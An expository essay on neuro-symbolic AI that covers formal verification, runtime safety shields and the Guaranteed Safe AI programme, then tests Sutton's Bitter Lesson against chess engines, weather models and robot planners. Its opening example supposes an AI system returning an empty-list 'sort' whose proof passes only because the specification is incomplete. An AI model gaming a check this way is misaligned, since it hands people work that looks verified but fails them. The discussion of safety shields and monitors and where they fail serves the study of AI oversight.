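The second premise is true by definition. Whether the conclusion holds depends on what is guaranteed. The guarantee might be that a derivation follows from its premises, that a formal statement matches what people meant, or that a model of the world is right.

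### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Suppose a clinic asks an AI system for a program that puts appointments in date order, with a proof that the result is in order. Each date is a whole number, counted in days. The system could return this Lean code:

```lean
def sort (dates : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sort_ordered (dates : List Nat) :
    (sort dates).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
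```

The program discards every appointment and returns an empty list. The theorem is that the output's dates are in chronological order, which is trivially true of an empty list. Lean correctly accepts the proof, but the clinic forgot to require that the output contain the same dates as the input. Adding that requirement leaves only one correct output for each input, and the theorem then matches what the clinic meant.

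The appointments could still come out in the wrong order. If a receptionist types 4/3 for 4 March and the software reads it as 3 April, the program will sort correctly but use the wrong date. No proof about sorting can reveal this, because the mistake is in how the numbers correspond to real appointments.

Srinivasan and colleagues face the same problem in drug design. Their system starts with a few molecules known to block a protein, only five in the main case. A symbolic learner writes a description of suitable molecules, a language model proposes new ones, and the system rejects any that don't fit the description. Ideally,

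$$N \subseteq S \subseteq X$$

where N is the set of molecules the network proposes, S the set that fits the description, and X the set the chemists want. Rejection guarantees that every accepted molecule is in S. It can't guarantee that S lies within X, because nobody has a full definition of X. And if the description sets a limit on predicted toxicity, a molecule can meet it and still be poisonous.

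Language models' translation errors make such gaps more likely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, warns that checking an agent's plan against a wrong translation can give false assurance.

### A safety shield step by step

A shield is a filter that blocks disallowed actions while a system is running. Imagine a network that drives a warehouse robot towards a shelf. Every half second, it chooses to accelerate, hold its speed or brake. Accelerating and braking both change the speed by 2 metres per second each second. At speed v, with braking strength b, the robot needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. The shield therefore permits an action only if

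$$\frac{v'^2}{2b} \le d'$$

where v′ and d′ are the speed and the distance to the shelf after the next half second. Otherwise it replaces the action with braking. Suppose the robot is 3 metres from the shelf and moving at 2 metres per second.

| Network proposes | Speed afterwards | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Shield's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 3 m/s | 1.75 m | 2.25 m | Brakes instead |
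| Hold speed | 2 m/s | 2 m | 1 m | Permits it |
| Brake | 1 m/s | 2.25 m | 0.25 m | Permits it |

Braking shortens the distance needed to stop by exactly the distance the robot travels. So if the robot can stop in time now, it can still do so after braking, and the shield always has a safe action available. A robot that starts in a safe state therefore never crashes into the shelf, whatever action the network outputs, and the designers can guarantee this without understanding the network's weights.

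This proof assumes that the brakes work as modelled. If the network holds the robot's speed for two steps, the robot is 1 metre from the shelf and needs exactly 1 metre to stop, so the shield permits both steps. On a wet floor that halves the braking strength, the robot would need 2 metres and would hit the shelf at about 1.4 metres per second. The designers could put the weaker braking into the rule, which would make the robot slower but safe on both floors. The rule would still not protect a person stepping out from behind the shelf, because the model contains no moving obstacles. If a second network estimates the distance from camera images, its mistakes can also lead the shield to permit an unsafe step.

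The shield also doesn't guarantee that the robot does its job, since a robot that never moves obeys the rule too. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* highlights a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers. In that study, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks. For example, if an agent cancels a flight and a filter then blocks the replacement booking, the customer has no flight even though the filter worked as designed. The survey calls such runtime monitoring the most mature approach and the only one with demonstrated use in production, but the monitoring's guarantees cover only one or a few steps.

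### The Guaranteed Safe AI programme

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which David Dalrymple and colleagues published in 2024, proposes a similar design for much more powerful systems. It has three components:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world.
- **Safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a program that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

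For the robot, the world model is the equations of motion, the specification is "never hit the shelf", and the proof is the argument about braking. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had made the stronger claim in *Provably safe systems* that building systems that provably meet their requirements is the only way to guarantee safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI).

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds raises two objections to proving the network itself safe instead. He says that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools, and that proofs which treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact don't apply to the real model. Omohundro agrees that directly verifying transformers is impractical. He wants the AI system to supply a proof with each solution, and a simple gatekeeper to check the proof before the solution can affect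 the world.

Hatfield-Dodds's main objection also applies to the gatekeeper. He argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality, which is partly unknown.

### Objections about the physical world and people

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) develops this objection with examples, including the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that software, but the proof covered only bugs in the program, not the landing itself or a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

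Biology is harder to model. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make dangerous sequences. Dickson replies that predicting a new virus's effects precisely would require simulating a whole human body, with about 36 trillion cells, over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. He sees even less hope of proving that a chatbot's answer will not mislead anyone, because that depends on who reads it and what they do with it. A genuine photograph, for example, can mislead people when someone shows it out of context.

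In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann argues that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything that could really happen and possibly more. For example, a model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. For viruses, she proposes checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell. If none can, the virus cannot infect people. This test doesn't require simulating a human body, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

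This is a good answer to the demand for a full simulation, but it is also difficult, because the check must not miss any protein that opens a way into the cell. It also covers only infection, and Dickson points out that someone could do harm by inserting a sequence directly into a cell's DNA. Omohundro's version avoids the biological check by having the machine make only sequences on a list that a safety board has approved. A proof could then cover the comparison with the list, but the board would still have to judge which sequences are safe.

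Dickson also assumes that the programme promises a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that a specification can instead limit the probability of harm. Suppose the proof shows that the system breaks the specification with probability at most ε as long as the model holds. If δ is the probability that reality departs from the model, and σ the probability that the specification allows something harmful, then

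$$P(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon + \delta + \sigma$$

If ε is one in a billion and δ is one in a thousand, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the model, so a better proof would barely change the total. People have to estimate δ and σ from experience, testing and judgement, as they would for any other system.

Monitoring can reduce the harm when a model fails. Ammann proposes comparing observations with the model's predictions and switching to a more cautious controller when they differ. The warehouse robot could detect that it was slowing down too little, although perhaps too late. Monitoring makes sense even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model, which may be wrong. This answers a critic who commented on Ammann's post that monitoring would be pointless if there were really a guarantee.

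Ammann partly accepts the objection about people. She considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on particular individuals' behavior, and better suited to electrical grids and supply chains. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes formal world models in its research agenda but says they remain hard to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learning them from data and measuring their error. The measured error could provide evidence about δ in conditions like those in the data, but not in unfamiliar ones.

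Guarantees may also limit what a system can do. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume that it is safe, and an AGI if it always matches or exceeds human ability. They prove that no system can have all three properties under these definitions. A puzzle like Turing's halting problem illustrates this. A program sends the system the question "Will this program ever stop?" The program stops if the answer is no and otherwise runs forever. Both yes and no would be false, so a safe system has to decline to answer, and the program runs forever. Someone who trusts the system can work out that the program will never stop, but the system cannot say so without making it false. Such self-referential questions affect networks and hybrids alike, and they have little bearing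 on whether a system could safely run a power grid.

### Progress in 2025 and 2026

The British research agency ARIA funds Safeguarded AI, the largest test of these ideas that their critics and supporters discuss. ARIA originally planned to use advanced AI to build a gatekeeper and demonstrate it in at least one narrow domain. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that he cancelled the part that would have trained specialised models because he expected general models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

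Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), reports that the programme has moved £18 million from training models to building verification tools and now focuses on cybersecurity first. She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. Software is a sensible place to start because its behaviour follows written rules. An earlier American programme put verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, into a manned helicopter, and they withstood sustained attacks by testers.

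Language models have made it much easier to prove that programs meet formal specifications. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) describes tests of "vericoding", in which models generate both a program and its proof. The success rate depended heavily on the programming language.

| Language | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% |
| Rust | 44% |
| Lean | 27% |

Dafny's built-in solver finds many proof steps automatically, which probably explains part of the difference. The success rate on a related task, automatic verification, rose from 68% to 96% in a year. The failures matter less than they would in ordinary programming because a checker rejects any program without a valid proof. But the results measure only whether a program meets its specification, not whether the specification describes what the user wants.

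By October 2026, the same approach had worked on widely used software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs cover the compiled code that a processor runs, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. A library with these properties can still return wrong results, because security is only part of correctness.

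Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications and models. Their company sells verification, so they have an interest in this claim, but the clinic's empty list shows why they are right. They still think imperfect formalisation is useful for finding bugs. When Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had a model formalise one of Anthropic's software kits, it produced 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts.

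### How readable are symbols?

The trust argument's first premise is that people can inspect explicit rules. This is easy for the robot's shield, which is one inequality, but much harder for Cyc, which has 25 million or more common-sense rules. Someone who spent ten seconds on each rule and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 35 years to read them all, and would still not know which combinations lead to wrong conclusions.

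A person can check a symbolic component's answer by reading the rules that led to it, which may number only a few dozen. This is an advantage over a neural network, whose answer may depend on billions of weights. But checking one answer doesn't show that the next will be right.

Machine-written proofs can be longer still. Smith (2026) reports 180 million lines in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, and Keles (2026) puts the length at a billion in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Even the lower figure would take about 25 working years to read at one line per second. A small checker can confirm every step, so people need to read only the statement, its definitions and the assumptions. Ammann says that trust then "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

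Trusting Cyc's conclusions means checking all of its hand-written rules, because each is an assumption, and a false one can produce false conclusions even if every inference is sound. A proof of 180 million lines can be easier to trust than a knowledge base with far fewer rules, because the proof leaves a person only a short list of things to check. Readability depends on how much a person has to read, not on whether the system uses symbols, so a network with three weights might be easier to understand than either the proof or the knowledge base.

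A formal proof is symbolic, so any guarantee that rests on one needs symbolic computation somewhere, but that computation can be outside the AI system. Claude's proofs are about libraries that run without Claude, and a designer can prove that a compiled network such as Loom carries out its instructions correctly. The trust argument therefore supports using symbolic methods to check AI systems and their products, but it does not show that an intelligent system must contain a symbolic part.

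Some knowledge may also be hard to turn into rules that anyone can verify. *The Singapore Consensus* gives the example of a physicist who can write a program to steer a rocket, but not one that recognises her mother's face the way she does. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to turn a larger share of their knowledge into verified code. Face recognition is hard even to specify, because nobody can state in rules which images show a particular person. A hybrid could prove what follows from a network's identification of a person, but only testing could show how often the identification is right.

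## The argument from scale, tested in chess, weather forecasting and robotics

The best-known argument against giving AI systems hand-built parts, including symbolic ones, comes from the history of the field. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes from 70 years of research that general methods that exploit computing power are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for what it achieves.

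### Sutton's argument

The essay has three premises:

1. Computing power gets exponentially cheaper, so far more of it becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes.
2. Search and learning keep improving as they get more computing power.
3. Human knowledge built into a system helps at first, but later holds it back.

Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only the methods for making discoveries and leave out what people have already discovered.

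His evidence comes from four fields. In 1997 a program based on massive search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, this time with learning from self-play as well as search. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

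The falling price of computing is not enough to show that hand-written knowledge later becomes a handicap. Suppose a hand-written rule makes a program as strong as one with ten times the computing power, and the power that a dollar buys doubles every two years. In under seven years, a program without the rule will be as strong as today's program with it. But the program with the rule can use the new computers too, so it should still have a tenfold advantage. Sutton therefore adds that time spent on one approach is time not spent on the other, that researchers become attached to their own ideas, and that hand-written knowledge complicates a system in ways that make it harder to scale. He admits that knowledge and computing power need not conflict, but says that in practice they tend to.

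Search, one of the two methods Sutton recommends, is symbolic in a game like chess, since it applies explicit rules to discrete positions. His history therefore supports the claim that hand-written knowledge works less well than knowledge a machine finds for itself, which is different from the claim that one kind of computation works better than several. AlphaGo Zero, which combined a neural network with tree search and learned its strategy from self-play, was a hybrid that fits Sutton's advice.

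### Sutton, Marcus and Kaelbling

In 2025, according to Scientific American, Sutton said that the bitter lesson "still applies to today's AI" and that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake." He treats symbolic parts as hand-crafted, which is much truer of Cyc, with its millions of hand-written rules, than of tree search.

Sutton is less sure that his essay "The Bitter Lesson" supports scaling up language models. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview published by Patel, he said that these models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", because they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. He also called the lesson an observation about one 70-year period, which need not hold for the next 70 years.

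Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue against the view that "scaling is all you need". They object that networks need a lot of data, do badly in conditions unlike their training, and can give outputs that break known constraints. They call neuro-symbolic AI "likely necessary for progress", because reliable answers about objects in the world require a model of that world, but "not sufficient on its own". They also argue that logical reasoning depends on substituting one symbol for another and therefore requires a solver separate from the language model. The attention heads that handle variables in Llama3-70B are evidence against that inference, because they do some of this substitution inside the network, although only approximately.

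Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the dispute is a distraction. "I'm a magpie," she told *Nature*. "I'll do anything that makes my robots better." In her view, symbols help a system apply what it knows to new situations but reduce accuracy where rules have many exceptions, so she would use them only where they help. She considers Cyc's attempt to turn common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea". Her position includes no prediction about general intelligence, and researchers who follow it would choose methods by testing them on particular tasks.

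### What AI researchers were asked

Supporters of hybrids often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). It had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. Two-thirds worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America.

Respondents to one question estimated the "minimal percentage of symbolic AI techniques required for reaching human-level reasoning". Of those who answered, 61.8% put it at 50% or more, including 24.8% who put it at 75% or more. The other 38.2% put it at 25% or less. Only slightly over 55% of respondents chose to answer the questions on reasoning, so the 61.8% represents about a third of the whole sample. The percentage is also ambiguous, because it could refer to a system's code, its computation or its reasoning steps, and these shares would be very different. In AlphaGeometry,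 for example, the symbolic engine did nearly all of the deduction, while the network held most of the stored numbers.

The same people did not define reasoning in symbolic terms. Only 23.7% thought a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning, and 37.4% thought it must guarantee correct results.

On a separate question, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. In early 2025 those approaches already included both hybrids such as AlphaProof and language models that called interpreters, so the question was broader than whether neural networks alone would be enough, which is how Scientific American describes it. Someone could also doubt scaling without wanting more symbolic computation. LeCun, whose view Fortune (2025) sets beside the result, thinks larger language models will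 not be enough to reach human-level AI, but he also rejects neuro-symbolic methods.

Many researchers in the survey doubted scaling. It took place before language models reached gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and opinions may have changed since.

### Chess with and without search

Sutton's first example, chess, is more mixed than his essay suggests. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2002) reports that the machine that beat Kasparov examined more than 100 million positions a second on average, but its chips also recognised about 8,000 human-designed patterns on the board. Its victory showed that search was valuable, but not that chess knowledge had become useless.

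The later history of Stockfish fits the essay better. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which skips moves that cannot change the result. If one move secures a draw, and the first reply examined to another move wins the player's queen for nothing, the program can reject the second move without looking at the other replies. For years, Stockfish judged the positions at the end of each line with hand-written rules about factors such as material and king safety. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network for this. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) still lists handcrafted evaluation among the parts of Stockfish 17, but the developers had already removed it in version 16.1, according to the February 2024 release notes.

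Learned evaluation thus replaced hand-written evaluation, but the search remained. Stockfish's search still contains many hand-written rules for cutting branches short, and its developers test changes to them over thousands of games. This history supports Sutton's claim that learned knowledge displaces human knowledge, but the resulting program combines neural and symbolic computation.

The other leading engine, Leela Chess Zero, is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, with a large network and a much smaller search. In 2017, AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Its better evaluation of each position made up for examining nearly 900 times fewer of them. Each evaluation took far more arithmetic, though, so AlphaZero still needed a lot of computing power and ran on specialised chips.

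*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites an April 2026 list that rates Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444. By the Elo formula, Leela would score about 23% against Stockfish, counting a draw as half a point. But *Chessformer* (2026) reports that Leela, with a new network of 191 million weights, won several elite computer tournaments in which Stockfish also played. Which of these two hybrids is stronger therefore seems to depend on the network, the hardware and the time limits.

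Switching off search can show how much it adds. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) did this with an earlier Leela network, and also tested a 270-million-weight transformer that Google DeepMind had trained to predict Stockfish's evaluations. The amounts of computation in the table assume about 30 legal moves per position.

| Player | Network evaluations per move | Tournament rating |
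|---|---|---|
| Leela, choosing the move its network prefers | 1 | 2292 |
| DeepMind's transformer, scoring every legal move | About 30 | 2299 |
| Leela, scoring the position after every legal move | About 30 | 2418 |
| Leela with search | About 400 | 2858 |

Search raised Leela's rating by 566 points compared with playing its network's first choice, so the network alone would score about 4% against the full system. Search also used about 400 times as much computation per move. A player with a strict limit on computing might therefore prefer the network alone, and a larger network might recover some of the difference.

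Networks without search can still beat most people. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that BT4, another Leela network, won all five games against a person rated above 2100 using one forward pass per move. The word "grandmaster" in that title is open to question. DeepMind's transformer was rated 2895 against people in fast online games but only 2299 in the tournament with other programs, and *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) avoids the word on the grounds that it goes beyond the evidence.

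These networks also depend on search in training. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that Leela's network, like AlphaZero's, learns to copy the search's choices. If the search tried one move 300 times out of 400 and another 100 times, the network learns to give them probabilities of 75% and 25%. DeepMind's transformer learned from Stockfish, which also searches. When such a network plays a strong move in one pass, it relies on what it learned from many earlier searches by another program.

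The network may have learned to do some of that search internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that they could often read Leela's best move two turns ahead from its internal vectors. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* adds that learned preferences can override this look-ahead.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* gives two reasons why learning to copy a search is not ideal preparation for playing without one. First, a move that a search rates highly may win only if the player then finds several exact moves, which a player without search may miss. Second, a weaker player gets into positions that rarely occur in games between players that search. The paper therefore continues training Leela's network, rewarding it for winning games that it plays without search. A network can improve this way using only the rules of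 chess, although this one had already learned from search.

Chess strongly supports the premise that search and learning improve with computing power. It gives little support to the idea that learning alone is enough, because the best programs still search when they play. General language models play far worse than specialised chess networks. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported in April 2026 that no known general language model had reached competition level by reasoning in words.

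### A weather simulator with a learned correction

The knowledge built into weather forecasts is much better than chess players' rules of thumb, because it consists of the laws of physics. A conventional forecasting program divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. Many clouds are smaller than a box, so the program also needs formulas that estimate their average effect. These formulas, which scientists write by hand, are a major source of error.

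Google's NeuralGCM keeps the equations of motion and replaces the hand-written estimates with a neural network. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*. In simplified form, the rate of change of the atmosphere's state x is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \Phi(x) + \Psi_\theta(x)$$

where Φ is the known physics and Ψ is a network with weights θ. Suppose a box of air is at 20.0 degrees. The physics calculates that incoming warm air heats it by 0.5 degrees an hour, and the network estimates from the column of air above and below it that clouds and radiation cool it by 0.2. After an hour, the box is at 20.3 degrees. The program repeats this for every box and every quantity, in short steps.

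The developers trained the network by running the whole simulator forward, comparing the result with past weather, and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. They began with six-hour forecasts and worked up to five days. Gradients can pass back through the simulator because its equations are smooth, so NeuralGCM avoids the difficulty that LeCun raised about logic. The network also learns to correct for the simulator's errors.

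*Learning Skillful Medium-Range Global Weather Forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes GraphCast, a Google DeepMind network that has no equations of motion. It predicts the weather six hours ahead from the current weather and the weather six hours earlier, and feeding its predictions back in extends the forecast to ten days. GraphCast was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. It produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, while the conventional system needs a supercomputer.

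NeuralGCM and purely learned models are about equally accurate for forecasts of one to ten days. NeuralGCM reproduces some physical relationships better, such as the balance between winds and pressure differences. Given sea temperatures, it can also simulate the atmosphere for decades, which GraphCast was not designed to do. This ability is not unique to hybrids. *ACE2* (Watt-Meyer and colleagues, 2024) describes a learned climate model that also runs stably for as long as its users want, although it includes some physics by adjusting each step so that the total amounts of dry air and moisture balance.

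NeuralGCM, which has physical equations built in, was not clearly worse than GraphCast, which does well without them. This comparison weakens both the claim that built-in knowledge holds systems back and the claim that a forecaster must contain the equations.

Like the chess networks, both models depend heavily on the older method. They learned from ERA5, a record of past weather that the European weather centre made by combining observations with a physical simulator's forecasts. The simulator fills in places where nobody took measurements, so networks trained on ERA5 learn partly from its output. This dependence may be avoidable. In *GraphDOP* (2024), Alexe and colleagues at the European centre describe a network that learns from observations alone and makes useful forecasts up to five days ahead.

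### Storms stronger than any in training

The equations of motion apply to strong storms as well as weak ones, but a network may not work for a storm unlike any in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* They trained several versions of FourCastNet, a purely learned model, on weather from 1979 to 2015, including one version with all the data and another with tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5 removed. They then tested the versions on later storms in category 5, the strongest.

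All versions scored about equally well on ordinary measures of accuracy for global weather, but the one trained without strong cyclones could not forecast the category 5 storms accurately. Other versions were trained without strong cyclones from just one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific, and had some success with category 5 storms there. The network could therefore transfer what it had learned about strong storms from one ocean to another, but it could not extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones.

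Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in GraphCast and two other learned models. Their *Numerical Models Outperform AI Weather Forecasts of Record-Breaking Extremes* compares forecasts of record heat, cold and wind. The European centre's physical model had smaller errors at nearly all forecast lengths, and the learned models tended to predict less extreme weather than occurred.

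These results favour built-in physics for unprecedented weather, but neither study tested NeuralGCM. A hybrid's learned part can still fail outside its training data, and Kochkov and colleagues say that NeuralGCM does not extrapolate to substantially different future climates. Its smallest grid boxes are roughly 80 kilometres wide, too large to represent the core of a hurricane. A hybrid may therefore be less useful for extreme storms than a full physical model.

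Learned models have become very good at forecasting hurricanes like those of the past. Google DeepMind's hurricane model learned from reanalysed weather data and records of nearly 5,000 cyclones. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) reports that its three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones, and that the US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) reports that in the 2026 season, up to 6 September, the model predicted storm paths better than the center's official forecasts did, by up to 30% at five days. It predicted storm strength about as well as the official forecasts did.

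The comparison is impressive because the center's forecasters can consult many models, including physical ones, but it covers only part of one season. The result does not contradict the FourCastNet experiment, since DeepMind gave its model the strong storms that Sun and colleagues had deliberately withheld. The hurricane results support Sutton's case for learning from large amounts of data, but the experiment shows that more computing power cannot always replace missing examples.

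### Planning and movement in a simulated robot

The symbolic planner seems to explain only part of the hybrid system's advantage in the Tower of Hanoi comparison from Tufts University. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compares the hybrid, entirely in simulation, with vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

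In the hybrid, a standard planning program worked out the sequence of moves. A trained image detector then located the blocks, and small networks carried out each grasp and placement. Both purely neural systems were versions of π0, an openly available model that the researchers trained further on the task. One received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi", while the other received a correct plan, one instruction at a time.

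Moving three blocks takes seven moves, so if errors are independent, the chance of finishing is the single-move success rate raised to the seventh power. The table shows this prediction beside the results.

| | π0 alone | π0 with a correct plan | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single move | 87% | 59.6% | 99% |
| Three blocks, predicted from single moves | 38% | 3% | 93% |
| Three blocks, measured | 34% | 0% | 95% |
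| Four blocks, measured | 0% | 0% | 78% |

The single-move rates nearly predict the three-block results, even if we assume no difference in planning. Duggan and colleagues likewise attribute π0's failures mainly to poor grasps and placements rather than to a wrong order of moves. The moves were not really independent, since π0 usually finished once it got past the first few steps, but the calculation shows how much of the gap more reliable grasping and placement could explain.

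π0 did worse when it was given a correct plan, which suggests that planning was not the obstacle. The version given plans may have done worse because it had to learn many different instructions, while the other could partly memorise a single routine. With four blocks, both versions seemed to repeat what they had learned for three. The hybrid's planner did help there, because it worked out a new sequence for a tower the system had never seen.

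Its advantage in energy was large both in training and in use.

| | π0 alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 40 hours | 34 minutes |
| Training energy | 68.5 megajoules | 0.85 megajoules |
| Power while working | 115 watts | 19 watts |
| Energy per three-block attempt | 7.96 kilojoules | 0.83 kilojoules |

Training π0 for this task took about 80 times as much energy as training the hybrid system, and each attempt took nearly ten times as much. Because π0 also failed more often, it used about 27 times as much energy for each tower it completed. The training figure leaves out the much larger amount of energy used to create π0, but π0 can be used for many tasks. The 68.5 megajoules used to train it here is about 19 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs a few dollars. The power a robot needs while working may matter more, especially if it runs on a battery.

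The experiment has other limits. It used only one puzzle, whose strict rules suit a planner, and one neural model from 2024. The software that trained π0 also applied an unnecessary conversion to the data, although the researchers say turning it off did not change the overall pattern. They separately tested GPT-5 as a planner working from images, and it gave the best possible plan in 84% of cases. Two much smaller models never gave a valid plan. A general network could therefore already do much of the planner's job, though it took about a minute per plan.

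The hybrid is also less hand-written than it sounds, because it inferred the rules of the game from 50 demonstrations of stacking. π0 learned from 300 examples, half of which were complete games. People did label the transitions between high-level states in the hybrid's demonstrations, and they designed it to describe each object's position relative to the robot's hand. Still, a general search program using learned rules is close to what Sutton recommends. The result supports Belle and Marcus's view that explicit structure is valuable when data is scarce, and it counts against Sutton's remark about symbolic elements more than against his essay.

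### Other robots and a general language model

Symbolic structure has helped in less specialised tests too. *NS-VLA* (2026) adds it to a vision-language-action model by splitting an instruction into parts before the network chooses movements. On a real robot arm, this system succeeded in 60 of 100 trials, compared with 40 of 100 for a comparable model without the added structure. The gap was 20 percentage points both on simple picking and on tasks that combined picking and placing. If the benefit came only from combining steps, the gap should have been smaller for picking, so some of it may come from other differences between the two models.

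*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) applies a division of labour like the one at Tufts to household tasks. A model that interprets images explores the rooms and records where things are. A search then builds a plan under explicit rules, so it never proposes taking milk from a closed fridge. Open models of 4 to 27 billion weights did substantially better this way than larger models that chose each action directly from images, and they produced less text. The rules have to describe every relevant action correctly, which is easier in a simulated home than in a real one.

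General language models have begun to control robots without being trained for a particular task. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis gave such models a simulated humanoid and ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. This supports Sutton's premise that general methods improve with computing power, since a model that learned mainly from text and images could direct a body at all. It is weaker evidence that one kind of computation is enough, because software has to turn the model's output into joint movements. The more of the walking and balancing that software does, the less the result shows about what the network can do alone.

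Astra's 61% also cannot be compared directly with the Tufts hybrid's 95%, because the robots and tasks were different. Astra failed in 39 episodes, which would be far too many for a factory, and the hybrid could only stack blocks. A direct comparison would give both systems the same arm and the same tasks, including some the hybrid's designers had not planned for, and would measure how much electricity each used.
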